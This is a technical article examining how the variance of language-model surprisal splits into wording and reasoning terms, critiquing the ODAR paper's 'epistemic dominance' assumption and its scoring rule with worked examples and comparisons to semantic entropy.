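# Splitting the variance of language-model surprisal into wording and reasoning, and the claim that reasoning dominates

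## Surprisal, its variance and two kinds of uncertainty

The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it, so less likely texts have higher surprisal. When a model answers the same question many times, the answers differ in surprisal. Some of that variation may come from the choice of words, and some from the choice of a way to solve the problem. The law of total variance, a basic rule of probability, lets us split the variance of surprisal into two such parts. In *ODAR*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (February 2026) assumed that the part due to reasoning is much larger on rigorous reasoning tasks. They used this assumption to justify penalizing answers whose surprisal varies a lot.

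### How a model writes an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one early draw can change the probabilities of everything that follows.

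Models usually write out intermediate steps before giving the final answer to a problem in mathematics or logic. A trace is the text a model generates while working on a question, including the final answer unless stated otherwise. (Grünefeld and colleagues exclude the final answer.) Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning to write traces of thousands of tokens, and longer traces tend to go with better scores on problems with checkable answers. That training rewards a correct final answer even if the steps before it are invalid. Partly for this reason, Grünefeld and colleagues put "reasoning" in quotation marks.

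Two runs on the same question differ mainly because of the random draws. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, so every run should in theory give the same text, but in practice the texts often differ. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

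The cause was rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The tiny numerical difference that results can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines switched to routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

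Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true and this fork affected only the wording. A fork between two ways of setting up an equation happens by the same mechanism. The sampler picks one token over another, and nothing in the procedure marks whether the choice is about phrasing or substance.

### Surprisal, entropy and varentropy

If a model gives a token probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 make a text with probability 1/64 and surprisal 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. *CIG* (2026), a study of information in group discussions, uses the same sum as the surprisal of a whole utterance. Many papers use natural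 logarithms instead of base 2, which multiplies every variance by the same constant and so doesn't change the share of the variance that comes from each source.

Entropy is the mean surprisal of draws from a distribution. Varentropy is the variance of the surprisal around that mean. Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012), in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths*, use varentropy to work out how far the compressed size of a file is likely to stray from its average. For a small example, suppose a model is about to write a linking word and has four candidates:

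| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Distance from the mean (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 1/2 | 1 | −0.75 |
| thus | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| hence | 1/8 | 3 | 1.25 |
| therefore | 1/8 | 3 | 1.25 |

The entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. The varentropy is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances in the last column, which is 0.6875 bits squared, so the standard deviation is about 0.83 bits.

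Varentropy and entropy can move in opposite directions, so varentropy is not a second measure of how uncertain the model is. If all four words had probability 1/4, the entropy would rise to 2 bits and the varentropy would fall to zero, because every word would be equally surprising. A model split evenly between four incompatible answers would also have zero varentropy over those answers.

Distributions with the same entropy can also differ widely, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists varentropy among its signals for this reason. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit and a varentropy of zero. If one token instead has a probability of 0.9 and forty others share the remaining 0.1 evenly, the entropy is still almost exactly 1 bit, but the varentropy is about 6.5 bits squared, because one draw in ten is much more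 surprising than the rest.

The same ideas apply to whole texts as to single tokens. Let x be the question, y a text that the model generates in reply, and L = −log p(y|x) the surprisal of that text. The model's probabilities for single tokens determine a probability for every possible text, and the variance of L over repeated runs, Var[L], is the varentropy of this distribution over texts.

### The law of total variance

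Let s be anything that sorts the texts into groups, such as the first word, the length, or the method of solution. Then

Var[L] = E[Var(L|s)] + Var(E[L|s])

Here E stands for an average. The first term on the right is the average variance of L within each group, weighted by the group's probability. The second term is the variance of the group means.

To prove the law, we write the difference between a text's surprisal and the overall mean as the sum of two differences, the text's surprisal minus its group's mean and the group's mean minus the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, within any group, the differences from the group's own mean cancel out. The averages of the two squares are the two terms of the law. The proof requires only that L has a finite variance, which is true for a model with a finite vocabulary and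 a cap on length because it can produce only finitely many texts.

As a check with numbers, suppose a model solves a problem by method A in half of its runs and by method B in the other half. With method A the surprisal is 10 bits or 14 bits, equally often. With method B it is 20 bits or 28 bits, again equally often. (Each figure stands for many texts. It takes 256 different texts of 10 bits each to make up a quarter of the probability.)

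- Method A has a mean of 12 and a variance of 4. Method B has a mean of 24 and a variance of 16.
- The average variance within a method is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.
- The two means lie 6 bits on either side of the overall mean of 18, so the variance between methods is 36.
- Computed directly, the four values lie 8, 4, 2 and 10 bits from 18. The squares are 64, 16, 4 and 100, and their average is 46, which is 10 + 36.

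The variance between methods thus makes up 36/46 of the total, or 78%.

The law holds for any s, even a trivial one. Suppose the 10-bit and 28-bit texts open by restating the question and the others do not. Sorting by this feature gives one group with mean 19 and variance 81, and another with mean 17 and variance 9. The average variance within a group is then 45, and the variance between groups is 1. The model and the total variance of 46 are unchanged, but the share between groups has dropped from 78% to 2%.

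Information theorists have used a similar split without giving the two parts any psychological meaning. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Lossless Data Compression with Side Information*, study how to compress one message, such as a person's genome, with the help of another, such as a reference genome. They prove that the variance of the message's surprisal, given the reference, is the average variance with the reference held fixed plus the variance that comes from changing the reference. The probability in their formula depends on the reference, whereas L above is the surprisal of a text given only the question. If someone compresses many genomes against a single reference, only the first part of the variance affects the result, but both parts do if each message comes with its own reference.

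One of their example sources has a binary reference that equals 1 a third of the time. The message bit equals 1 with probability 0.1 when the reference is 0, and with probability 0.6 when the reference is 1. For this source, the within-group term, which is the variance with the reference fixed, is about 0.63 bits squared. That is more than ten times the variance from changing the reference, which is about 0.06.

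### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge or data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

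Researchers used the law of total variance to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty before they applied this split to language models. In a scheme that *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits to Depeweg and colleagues, s stands for the parameters of a predictive model, which the training data only partly determine. The first term, called aleatoric, is the scatter of outcomes that would remain if the parameters were known. The second, called epistemic, is the disagreement between the parameter settings that the data still allow. In *Evidential Deep Learning*, Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2023) apply the same distinction to weather prediction, including forecasts of whether winter precipitation will fall as rain, snow, sleet or freezing rain. They note that more data from sparsely covered conditions can reduce the epistemic part.

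### The claim that reasoning dominates

ODAR is a system that sends every question to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model as well, then picks one answer from the candidates. In the appendix to the ODAR paper, Ma and colleagues apply the law of total variance to L, with s as the "reasoning path" behind a text. They call the first term aleatoric and attribute it to synonyms and phrasing, and they call the second epistemic and attribute it to uncertainty about the path. They assume that the second term is much larger than the first for rigorous reasoning tasks, and call this epistemic dominance.

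Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. On one reasoning path, it counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 numbers it counted twice, and gets 47. On another, it doesn't subtract the overlap and gets 53. The model could word each path in many ways. Epistemic dominance means that switching paths typically changes the surprisal of the text much more than rewording either path does.

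If epistemic dominance holds, it would be very useful, because almost all of the total variance would reflect doubt about the reasoning, and the total is much easier to estimate than its two parts. Estimating the total takes a batch of answers and the probabilities the model gave them, and nobody has to decide which answers share a path. Estimating the parts takes nested sampling. A researcher might draw twenty paths, then twenty continuations or rewordings of each, for four hundred texts in all. Ma and colleagues go further and replace the variance over many texts with the variance of token surprisal along a single text, which takes almost no extra computation once the text exists. Such a number could help to choose between candidate answers or to decide which ones a person should check. But if wording accounts for most of the variance, using it would penalize answers for unusual phrasing.

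The identity holds for every model and every way of grouping its texts, so it doesn't need testing. The names of its two terms vary between papers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) splits the entropy of a model's answers across several clarifications of one ambiguous question. It labels the average entropy within a clarification epistemic and the remainder aleatoric, the reverse of ODAR's labels. The identity allows the between-path term to be any fraction of the total from 0 to 1, so a case for epistemic dominance has to come from measurements or from further assumptions about how models write.

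## The derivation that introduced epistemic dominance

ODAR often produces several answers to a question and has to choose one. A small program first rates the question's difficulty from 0 to 1. Below 0.3, the fast model (GPT-5.1) answers alone. From 0.3 to 0.7, the slower model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks the fast model's answer and then writes its own, which makes two candidates. From 0.7 upwards, the slower model writes five solutions without seeing the fast model's answer, which makes six candidates in total. Ma and colleagues report that 35% of questions had two candidates and 24% had six. The system scores each candidate and returns the one with the lowest score.

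The score is the average surprisal of the text plus a penalty for surprisal that varies a lot. Ma and colleagues argue for the penalty in Appendix D of their paper. They start from a measure of risk, approximate it with a mean and a variance, and split the variance into wording and reasoning. They then assume epistemic dominance, which means the penalty falls mainly on doubtful reasoning. Finally, they replace the variance over many texts with the variance along one text.

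### Entropic risk

The entropic risk of an uncertain loss L is

J = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]

where γ is a positive number that sets how strongly to avoid risk. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) explains the same construction for gains instead of losses: put each value through an exponential function, take the average, then undo the exponential. Because the exponential grows so fast, large losses dominate the average. Suppose one gamble loses 0 or 10 with equal chances, and another always loses 5. Both lose 5 on average, but with γ = 1 the entropic risk of the first is about 9.3, while that of the second is 5.

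Control engineers use this measure to choose between ways of steering a system. Ordinary control minimizes the expected cost, which, according to *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026), often underestimates rare and extreme outcomes. Risk-sensitive control minimizes the entropic risk of the cost instead. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing a policy in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for picking actions. Each controller or policy leads to its own distribution of outcomes, so each has its own J.

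Ma and colleagues take L to be the surprisal of a text, −log p(y|x), and average over texts y that the model itself would write. The resulting J depends on the question x and the model, but not on any particular answer, because the average runs over all of them.

We can work out what this J is. The exponential of γ times the surprisal is p(y|x) raised to the power −γ, so

E[exp(γL)] = Σ p(y|x) · p(y|x)^(−γ) = Σ p(y|x)^(1−γ)

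J = (1/γ) log Σ p(y|x)^(1−γ)

where the sums run over all possible texts. The last expression is the Rényi entropy of order 1−γ. Rényi entropy is a family of measures that contains ordinary entropy as the case of order 1, and lower orders give more weight to improbable outcomes. Its general formula for order α is log(Σ p^α)/(1−α), and setting α = 1−γ gives J. Morales, Korbel and Rosas (2023), in *Thermodynamics of exponential Kolmogorov-Nagumo averages*, derive the same link for any discrete distribution, although their definition of Rényi entropy includes an extra factor of 1/(1−γ).

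In the earlier example of a model with two methods of solution, the texts have surprisals of 10, 14, 20 or 28 bits, and each value has a probability of a quarter. The model can therefore write 256 texts of 10 bits, 4,096 of 14 bits, 262,144 of 20 bits and 67,108,864 of 28 bits, which is 67,375,360 texts in total. With γ = 1 (and powers of 2 in place of e, to stay in bits), J is exactly the base-2 logarithm of that total, or about 26.0 bits. At this setting, J depends only on how many texts the model could write.

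All candidates from one model therefore share the same J for a given question, so J cannot rank them. Applying the formula to a single candidate does not help either. The surprisal of a fixed text has no variance, so the risk penalty disappears and J equals that surprisal. Across two models, J would favor the one with the lower Rényi entropy, whatever texts they had written.

J also does not measure correctness. A model that always wrote the same wrong solution would have J = 0, the lowest possible value. Ma and colleagues describe minimizing the variance as "mathematically equivalent to maximizing robustness against worst-case reasoning failures", but this would also require assuming that failures are the texts with high surprisal.

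J is exactly a Rényi entropy only if the texts come from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. ODAR runs GPT-5.1 at a temperature of 0.2 and Claude at 0.3, which makes probable tokens more likely. If the reported probabilities leave out this adjustment, J mixes two distributions. Even then, J is an average over all texts, so it can't rank candidates.

### From risk to a mean and a variance

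For small γ, we can replace exp(γL) with the first terms of its series, 1 + γL + γ²L²/2. Taking the logarithm and dividing by γ then gives

J ≈ E[L] + (γ/2) Var[L]

This is a standard result, and *Beyond Expectation* contains the same calculation for rewards. Information theorists derive it from Rényi entropy. *Rényi information for ergodic diffusion processes* (2007) gives the slope of Rényi entropy at order 1 as minus half the variance of the log-likelihood, so lowering the order from 1 to 1−γ raises the entropy by about γ/2 times the variance, which is the second term above.

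The approximation leaves out an infinite series of further terms, which Morales and colleagues write out in full. The first is γ²/6 times a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. The omitted terms matter because the exponential weights high and low losses differently, whereas a text with unusually low surprisal adds as much to the variance as one equally far above the mean.

The omitted terms are small only if γ is small compared with the spread of L. In the example with two methods, the mean is 18 bits and the variance is 46. (In bits, the variance term gains a factor of about 0.69.)

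| γ | Exact J (bits) | Mean plus variance term (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 33.9 |

The last approximation is higher than 28 bits, the surprisal of the least likely text, but the exact J can never exceed that surprisal. The standard deviation in this example is only about 7 bits. Traces whose surprisal varies by hundreds of bits would need a far smaller γ for the approximation to be accurate.

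When this approximation is used to choose between options, its error has to be small for all of them at once. Accuracy for each option separately is not enough, because the best option itself depends on γ. *Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for investors who pick the least risky of many financial positions. Ma and colleagues give no bound for texts, and they do not derive a value of γ.

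The expansion is correct as a limit, and penalizing its variance term is reasonable when choosing between distributions. But the mean and the variance are both averages over everything the model might write, so the expansion does not make J apply to individual candidates.

### The assumption and the direction of the bound

Ma and colleagues next split Var[L] over the reasoning path s, which they also call a "latent cognitive state". It is latent in that nobody observes it directly, and their scoring algorithm doesn't estimate it. Unlike in the scheme that *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes, the model's parameters are fixed here, and Var[L] is the variance of the model's own surprisal.

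Assumption 1, epistemic dominance, is then

Var(E[L|s]) ≫ E[Var(L|s)]

Ma and colleagues assume this for switches between "contradictory reasoning paths", but the left side of the formula also includes the variance between two correct methods that lead to the same answer.

They use the assumption to conclude that the total variance is a "tight lower-bound proxy for epistemic uncertainty". It is actually an upper bound. The total is the sum of the within-path and between-path terms, and neither can be negative, so the between-path term can't exceed the total. In the example with two methods, the between-group term was 36 or 1, depending on the grouping, and both values are below the total of 46.

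The total is an upper bound on the between-path term, so it is informative only when it is low, in which case the between-path term must be low too. A high total would imply a high between-path term only if the total were a lower bound. ODAR penalizes high variance, which could come entirely from wording.

Epistemic dominance would close this gap. If the between-path term is at least ten times the within-path term, it makes up at least 10/11 (about 91%) of the total. The total would then be a tight upper bound, and penalizing it would be almost the same as penalizing the between-path term. The mistake about the bound therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the whole connection between high variance and doubtful reasoning depend on the assumption of epistemic dominance.

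Ma and colleagues report no measurement of either term. They test ODAR's routing, prompts and scoring rule by changing parts of the system and comparing accuracy, which doesn't measure how the variance divides. Their data would not be enough to estimate the division either. For hard questions they have five solutions by one model, which would allow a rough estimate of the total variance, but splitting it would take several texts for each reasoning path.

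A later version of the paper could have added such a measurement, but the first version, which Ma and colleagues posted on 27 February 2026, was still the only one on the preprint record in early March. The paper's Hugging Face page, where researchers can discuss it, had no comments in June. For now, the assumption is supported only by its plausibility.

### The best case for the assumption

The intuition behind epistemic dominance is good. If a model writes "hence" instead of "thus", the rest of the solution can continue as before, but if it sets up the wrong equation, every later line changes. So a choice of reasoning path can affect the surprisal of hundreds of tokens, while many choices of wording affect only a few.

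A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a language model picks one of two paths with equal probability and then writes 1,000 tokens. Wording choices are independent and add 1 bit² of variance per token. Tokens on one path are on average 0.2 bits more surprising than tokens on the other.

- The within-path term is 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 bits squared.
- The average surprisals of the two paths differ by 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits, so each is 100 bits from the overall mean. The between-path term is 100² = 10,000 bits squared.
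- The between-path share is 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

With 100 tokens, both terms would be 100 and the share would be 50%. With 10 tokens, the share would be 9%. The variance from independent wording choices grows in proportion to the length of the text. A small shift that recurs at every token adds up before being squared, so its variance grows with the square of the length.

On these assumptions, long solutions favor epistemic dominance, and rigorous problems often need long solutions. Mathematical notation also leaves less room for rewording than ordinary prose. ODAR's settings are only partly favorable, because Ma and colleagues cap the slower model's answers at 1,024 tokens and the fast model's at 512, and instruct the fast model to use at most three intermediate steps.

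The argument's weak point is that two paths can differ in substance without differing in surprisal. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5, a model might fluently write every step of a path that doesn't account for the overlap. If that path has the same average surprisal as the correct one, the between-path term is zero, even though the two paths reach different answers.

Wording can also have lasting effects. A language model that begins in a terse style, or in another language, will probably continue that way, and this could shift the surprisal of the whole text as much as a change of method would. In the simple model, wording contributes less variance than reasoning only because its effects are independent from one token to the next.

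### From many texts to one

The derivation uses Var[L], the variance of surprisal over many texts. Ma and colleagues note that only one generated sequence is available when the system has to answer, so they substitute the time variance, which is the variance of token surprisal across the positions of one trace. They justify this with a "Weak Ergodicity Hypothesis". In physics, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs. Their hypothesis is that the time variance of a long and coherent chain of reasoning approximates Var[L], although L is the surprisal of a whole text and not of a token.

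On hard questions the system has five texts by the same model, so it could estimate Var[L] directly, though only roughly. But that estimate would be a single number for the whole batch, so it would not help to choose between the five. The time variance differs for each candidate, so substituting it for Var[L] turns a property of the model into a score for an answer.

In the simple model above, this step is also in tension with the assumption. A constant shift of 0.2 bits per token makes the between-path term large but leaves the variance along each text at 1. The shift changes the average surprisal, which the score already contains, but not the penalty.

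### The score for a candidate

For each candidate, ODAR calculates

raw score = (total surprisal ÷ number of characters) + 0.1 × time variance

Dividing by characters makes it easier to compare texts from models that tokenize text differently. The system then subtracts the model's average raw score on 2,000 calibration problems and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a candidate has 400 characters, a total surprisal of 60 and a time variance of 0.8. Its raw score is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. If its model averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the final score is 0.5. A candidate from the other model with a raw score of 0.30 would win if that model averages 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10, because its final score would be −0.5. The adjustment can change the order only between models, so the slower model's five solutions keep the order of their raw scores.

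Nearly the same formula follows more directly if the loss is the surprisal of a token picked at random from one finished text. The entropic risk of this loss is approximately the mean token surprisal plus γ/2 times the time variance. This risk has a separate value for each candidate, so it can be used to rank them, and deriving it requires neither reasoning paths nor an ergodicity hypothesis. If tokens average four characters, ODAR's raw score is a quarter of this quantity with γ = 0.8. For notation that averages two characters per token, the score is half of this quantity with γ = 0.4, so the variance penalty has less weight relative to the mean.

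This argument supports using the score to avoid texts that contain a few very improbable tokens. It gives no reason to think that those tokens mark bad reasoning rather than just an unusual word. Epistemic dominance was meant to supply that reason.

The paper gives two accounts of which tokens are used to compute the variance. In Appendix D.3, Ma and colleagues exclude formatting templates and repeated headers, and use only "the substantive reasoning steps". In Appendix P.2, they use all generated tokens except control tokens, such as those that mark the beginning and end of a text. The choice can raise or lower the variance. Suppose a fifth of the tokens are formatting with a surprisal of almost zero, and the rest have a variance of 1. Including the formatting lowers the variance to 0.84 if the other tokens have a mean surprisal of 0.5, but raises it to 1.44 if their mean is 2.

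It is also unclear how the researchers obtained token probabilities for Claude. They write that they requested them through a parameter of Anthropic's programming interface. But Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude from software built for OpenAI's models, lists requests for token probabilities as "Ignored" and the response field for them as "Always empty". The guide covers only that compatibility layer, so it does not rule out access by another route. ODAR skips the score and returns the slower model's answer when more than 20% of tokens lack probabilities, and Ma and colleagues report missing probabilities for fewer than 0.3% of questions. They also built a version of ODAR from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights can be downloaded. Other researchers could run these models locally, get the full probabilities, and use them to check the score and measure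 the two variance terms.

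## How the definition of a reasoning path sets the two terms

To measure the two variance terms on an open model, a researcher first has to decide which texts share a path. Ma and colleagues give no rule for this. They attribute the within-path term to wording "given a fixed, correct logic", although that term averages over all paths, including wrong ones. The missing rule matters because changing only the grouping can move the between-path share from 0 to 1.

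### Three candidates for a path

Under the strictest rule, two texts share a path only if their token strings are identical, so replacing "hence" with "thus" counts as a change of reasoning. If the rule compares whole texts, nothing can vary within a path, and the between-path share is 1 whenever there is any variance. If it compares only the steps before the final answer, the answer can still vary, but a model that has written "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" will almost always answer 47, so the share stays close to 1. Epistemic dominance would then hold for birthday messages as well as for proofs.

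A looser rule puts all solutions that use the same method on one path, which is probably closest to what Ma and colleagues have in mind. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5, one method subtracts the 6 shared numbers at the end, and another adds only the 14 multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3 to the 33 multiples of 3. Both give 47. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide methods. If one solution finds the 6 shared numbers by listing them and another by dividing 100 by 15, it isn't obvious whether they use the same method.

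The path could also be a hidden state, meaning the list of numbers that the model computes at one position in the text and turns into probabilities for the next token. This fits the phrase "latent cognitive state" best. However, if the weights are fixed, the hidden state depends only on the question and the tokens so far (apart from rounding). The model does not draw a secret plan at random and then write it out, because all the randomness comes from the sampled tokens. So the result depends on where we read the state:

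- Before the first token, the state is the same in every run. There is only one path, and the share is 0.
- After the last token, different texts will in general have left different states, so almost every text is its own path and the share is close to 1.
- After the first 50 tokens, sorting by hidden state is nearly the same as sorting by the first 50 tokens, and the share lies somewhere in between.

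Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) order such levels in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine the probabilities of meanings once someone has fixed a rule for when two texts mean the same thing. Neither step can be reversed, because each discards information. They note that a difference between two wordings of one meaning can therefore be epistemic at one level and aleatoric at another.

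### Finer paths raise the between-path term

The effect of dividing paths more finely follows from the law of total variance itself. Let s be a grouping of the texts and t a finer one, so that each t-group lies entirely inside one s-group. Let M = E[L|t] be the mean surprisal of the fine group to which a text belongs. Applying the law to M, with s as the grouping, gives

Var(M) = Var(E[M|s]) + E[Var(M|s)]

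Averaging the fine means inside a coarse group gives the coarse mean, so E[M|s] = E[L|s], and therefore

Var(E[L|t]) = Var(E[L|s]) + E[Var(M|s)]

The last term can't be negative, so the between-path term is at least as large for t as for s. The total variance stays the same, so the within-path term falls by as much as the between-path term rises.

The between-path term is 0 if all texts share one path, because E[L|s] is then constant, and it is the whole variance if each text is its own path, because E[L|s] is then just L. Grouping texts by their first token, then by their first two tokens, and so on moves from the first case to the second, and the between-path share never falls as the groups get finer. A researcher who fixes the first k tokens and resamples the rest has therefore partly chosen the result by choosing k.

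The result applies only to nested groupings, and the number of groups does not determine the between-group term. In the earlier example with a total variance of 46, sorting by method and sorting by whether the text restates the question both gave two groups, but the between-group terms were 36 and 1. Groupings by method and by final answer need not be nested either, because an arithmetic slip can make one method produce two answers, and two methods can produce the same answer.

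Biologists use the nested form of the law to explain why cells differ in how many RNA copies of a gene they contain. *The circadian oscillator analysed at the single‐transcript level* divides the variance by conditioning in turn on properties such as the time of day and the area of the cell, and calls what remains intrinsic noise. Conditioning on one more property could only shrink the intrinsic part or leave it the same. But the paper states which properties it conditions on, so a reader knows what "intrinsic" means there.

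### Wording inside the reasoning term

Suppose that anyone who has the text can tell which path it belongs to, as is true for token strings, hidden states and any fixed way of sorting texts by method. The probability of a text is then the probability of its path times the probability of the text given that path. Taking negative logarithms,

L = −log p(s) − log p(y|s)

where every probability is also conditional on the question. On a given path the first part is constant, and the average of the second part is the entropy of the texts on that path, which we can write as H(Y|s). So

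E[L|s] = −log p(s) + H(Y|s)

Averaging this over paths shows that the entropy of the texts equals the entropy of the paths plus the average entropy of the texts within a path. This is the chain rule for entropy, which *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) proves.

The between-path term is the variance of E[L|s]. This expectation varies because some paths are more probable than others and because some leave more freedom in how to write them. If a path is a method, this freedom is largely a matter of wording. The term that Ma and colleagues attribute to reasoning therefore includes differences in the entropy of wording.

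The two sources can also cancel. Suppose a model uses one method three quarters of the time, with six equally likely wordings, and another method one quarter of the time, with two equally likely wordings. Each of the eight texts has a probability of 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, so the between-path term is zero even though the model prefers one method.

The within-path term is the average varentropy of the texts on a path, so it doesn't measure freedom of wording either. A path with a thousand equally likely wordings would contribute nothing to it.

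(If the text leaves the path uncertain, for example because it skips the decisive step, the formula for E[L|s] needs a correction. We then have to subtract the average surprisal of the path given the text. Ma and colleagues allow for this case in their main text, where they write q(s|y) for a distribution over paths given an answer, but they never calculate it.)

### Three examples in bits

In each of these examples, a model picks one of two methods with probability 1/2 and then picks a wording.

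**(a) Equal numbers of equally likely wordings.** Each method has four wordings, so every text has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits. The variance and both of its parts are 0, even if one method gives 47 and the other gives 53.

**(b) Different numbers of wordings.** The two methods are equally likely, but one has two equally likely wordings and the other has eight. Each text that uses the first method has a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits, and each text that uses the second has a probability of 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits. The mean surprisal is 3 bits and the variance is 1. All of the variance is between the methods, even if both give the answer 47.

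**(c) Uneven wordings.** Each method has four wordings with conditional probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, like the four linking words in the first section. The texts have surprisals of 2, 3, 4 and 4 bits. Both methods have a mean of 2.75 bits, so the between-path term is 0 even if the methods contradict each other. The whole variance of 0.6875 lies within paths.

| Example | Total variance | Between-path term, path = method | Between-path term, path = exact text |
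|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.6875 |

In example (c), the between-path share rises from 0 to 1 when each wording counts as a path. Separating only the most common wording of each method from the other three is enough to raise the share to 82%, because the group means are then 2 and 3.5 bits and the between-path term is 0.5625.

Coarser groups have the opposite effect in example (b). If both methods give 47 and we sort by final answer, there is only one group, and the share drops from 1 to 0.

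The entries in the table don't depend on whether the two methods agree. The law uses only probabilities and a grouping, so we could swap the content of the texts without changing any entry. A between-path term can reflect contradiction only if the grouping does, or if contradictions happen to affect the probabilities.

### When the term would track contradiction

For two paths with probabilities p and 1 − p, whose mean surprisals differ by D bits, the between-path term is p(1 − p)D². In example (b) this is 1/4 × 2² = 1.

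One requirement is that different paths contradict each other. Sorting by final answer meets this requirement for problems with a single answer, and it puts two correct methods on the same path.

It may seem that we should also require every answer to have the same entropy of wording, so that wording drops out of the comparison. The between-path term would then be the varentropy of the answers, which is a poor measure of disagreement:

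| Split between two answers | Varentropy of the answers (bits²) | Entropy of the answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 92% and 8% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 |

The varentropy is highest when one answer has about 92% of the probability, and from there it falls as the disagreement grows.

The term p(1 − p)D² would detect contradictions if the gap D were large and of similar size whenever answers contradict each other, and it would then be largest for an even split. But at an even split both answers have the same −log p(s), so D is the difference between their values of H(Y|s). The term would therefore detect an evenly balanced contradiction only because the model can word one solution more freely than the other.

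Such a gap could arise because a model that has made a mistake may be less sure how to continue, so the wrong path would branch into more continuations. A wrong path could also have a higher mean because it is longer. But D could be close to zero for a fluent mistake like the forgotten overlap. The derivation in ODAR doesn't address whether contradictions usually produce a gap, which is an empirical question.

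ODAR's argument uses the total variance, so it works only if the within-path term is also small. Of these conditions, this is the only one that follows from epistemic dominance. In example (b), the within-path term is exactly zero, so epistemic dominance holds, but the two methods may still give the same answer. So even if someone confirmed epistemic dominance for paths defined by method, a high variance would not show that the model's answers conflict.

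### Grouping by meaning and taking the entropy

The main alternative uses entropy instead of variance. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, adding up the probabilities in each group and taking the entropy over the groups. They called the result semantic entropy.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. Merging the first two leaves groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 1.36 bits. (The paper prints lower values because it uses natural logarithms and appears to divide by the number of groups.)

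Of the terms in the chain rule, semantic entropy includes only the entropy of the groups and leaves out the entropy of wording within them. In all three examples above, it is 1 bit if the two methods give different answers and 0 if they give the same one. *CoE* (2026) notes that it is zero when all the probability falls on one meaning and, unlike varentropy, highest when the probability is spread evenly across meanings.

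Kuhn and colleagues grouped two answers as having the same meaning if each implied the other in the context of the question. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another made these judgments. The researchers labeled 300 answers by hand and found that the model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

They then tested how well the score predicted mistakes by a 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On trivia questions, ten samples contained an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was correct and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had an 83% chance of getting a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

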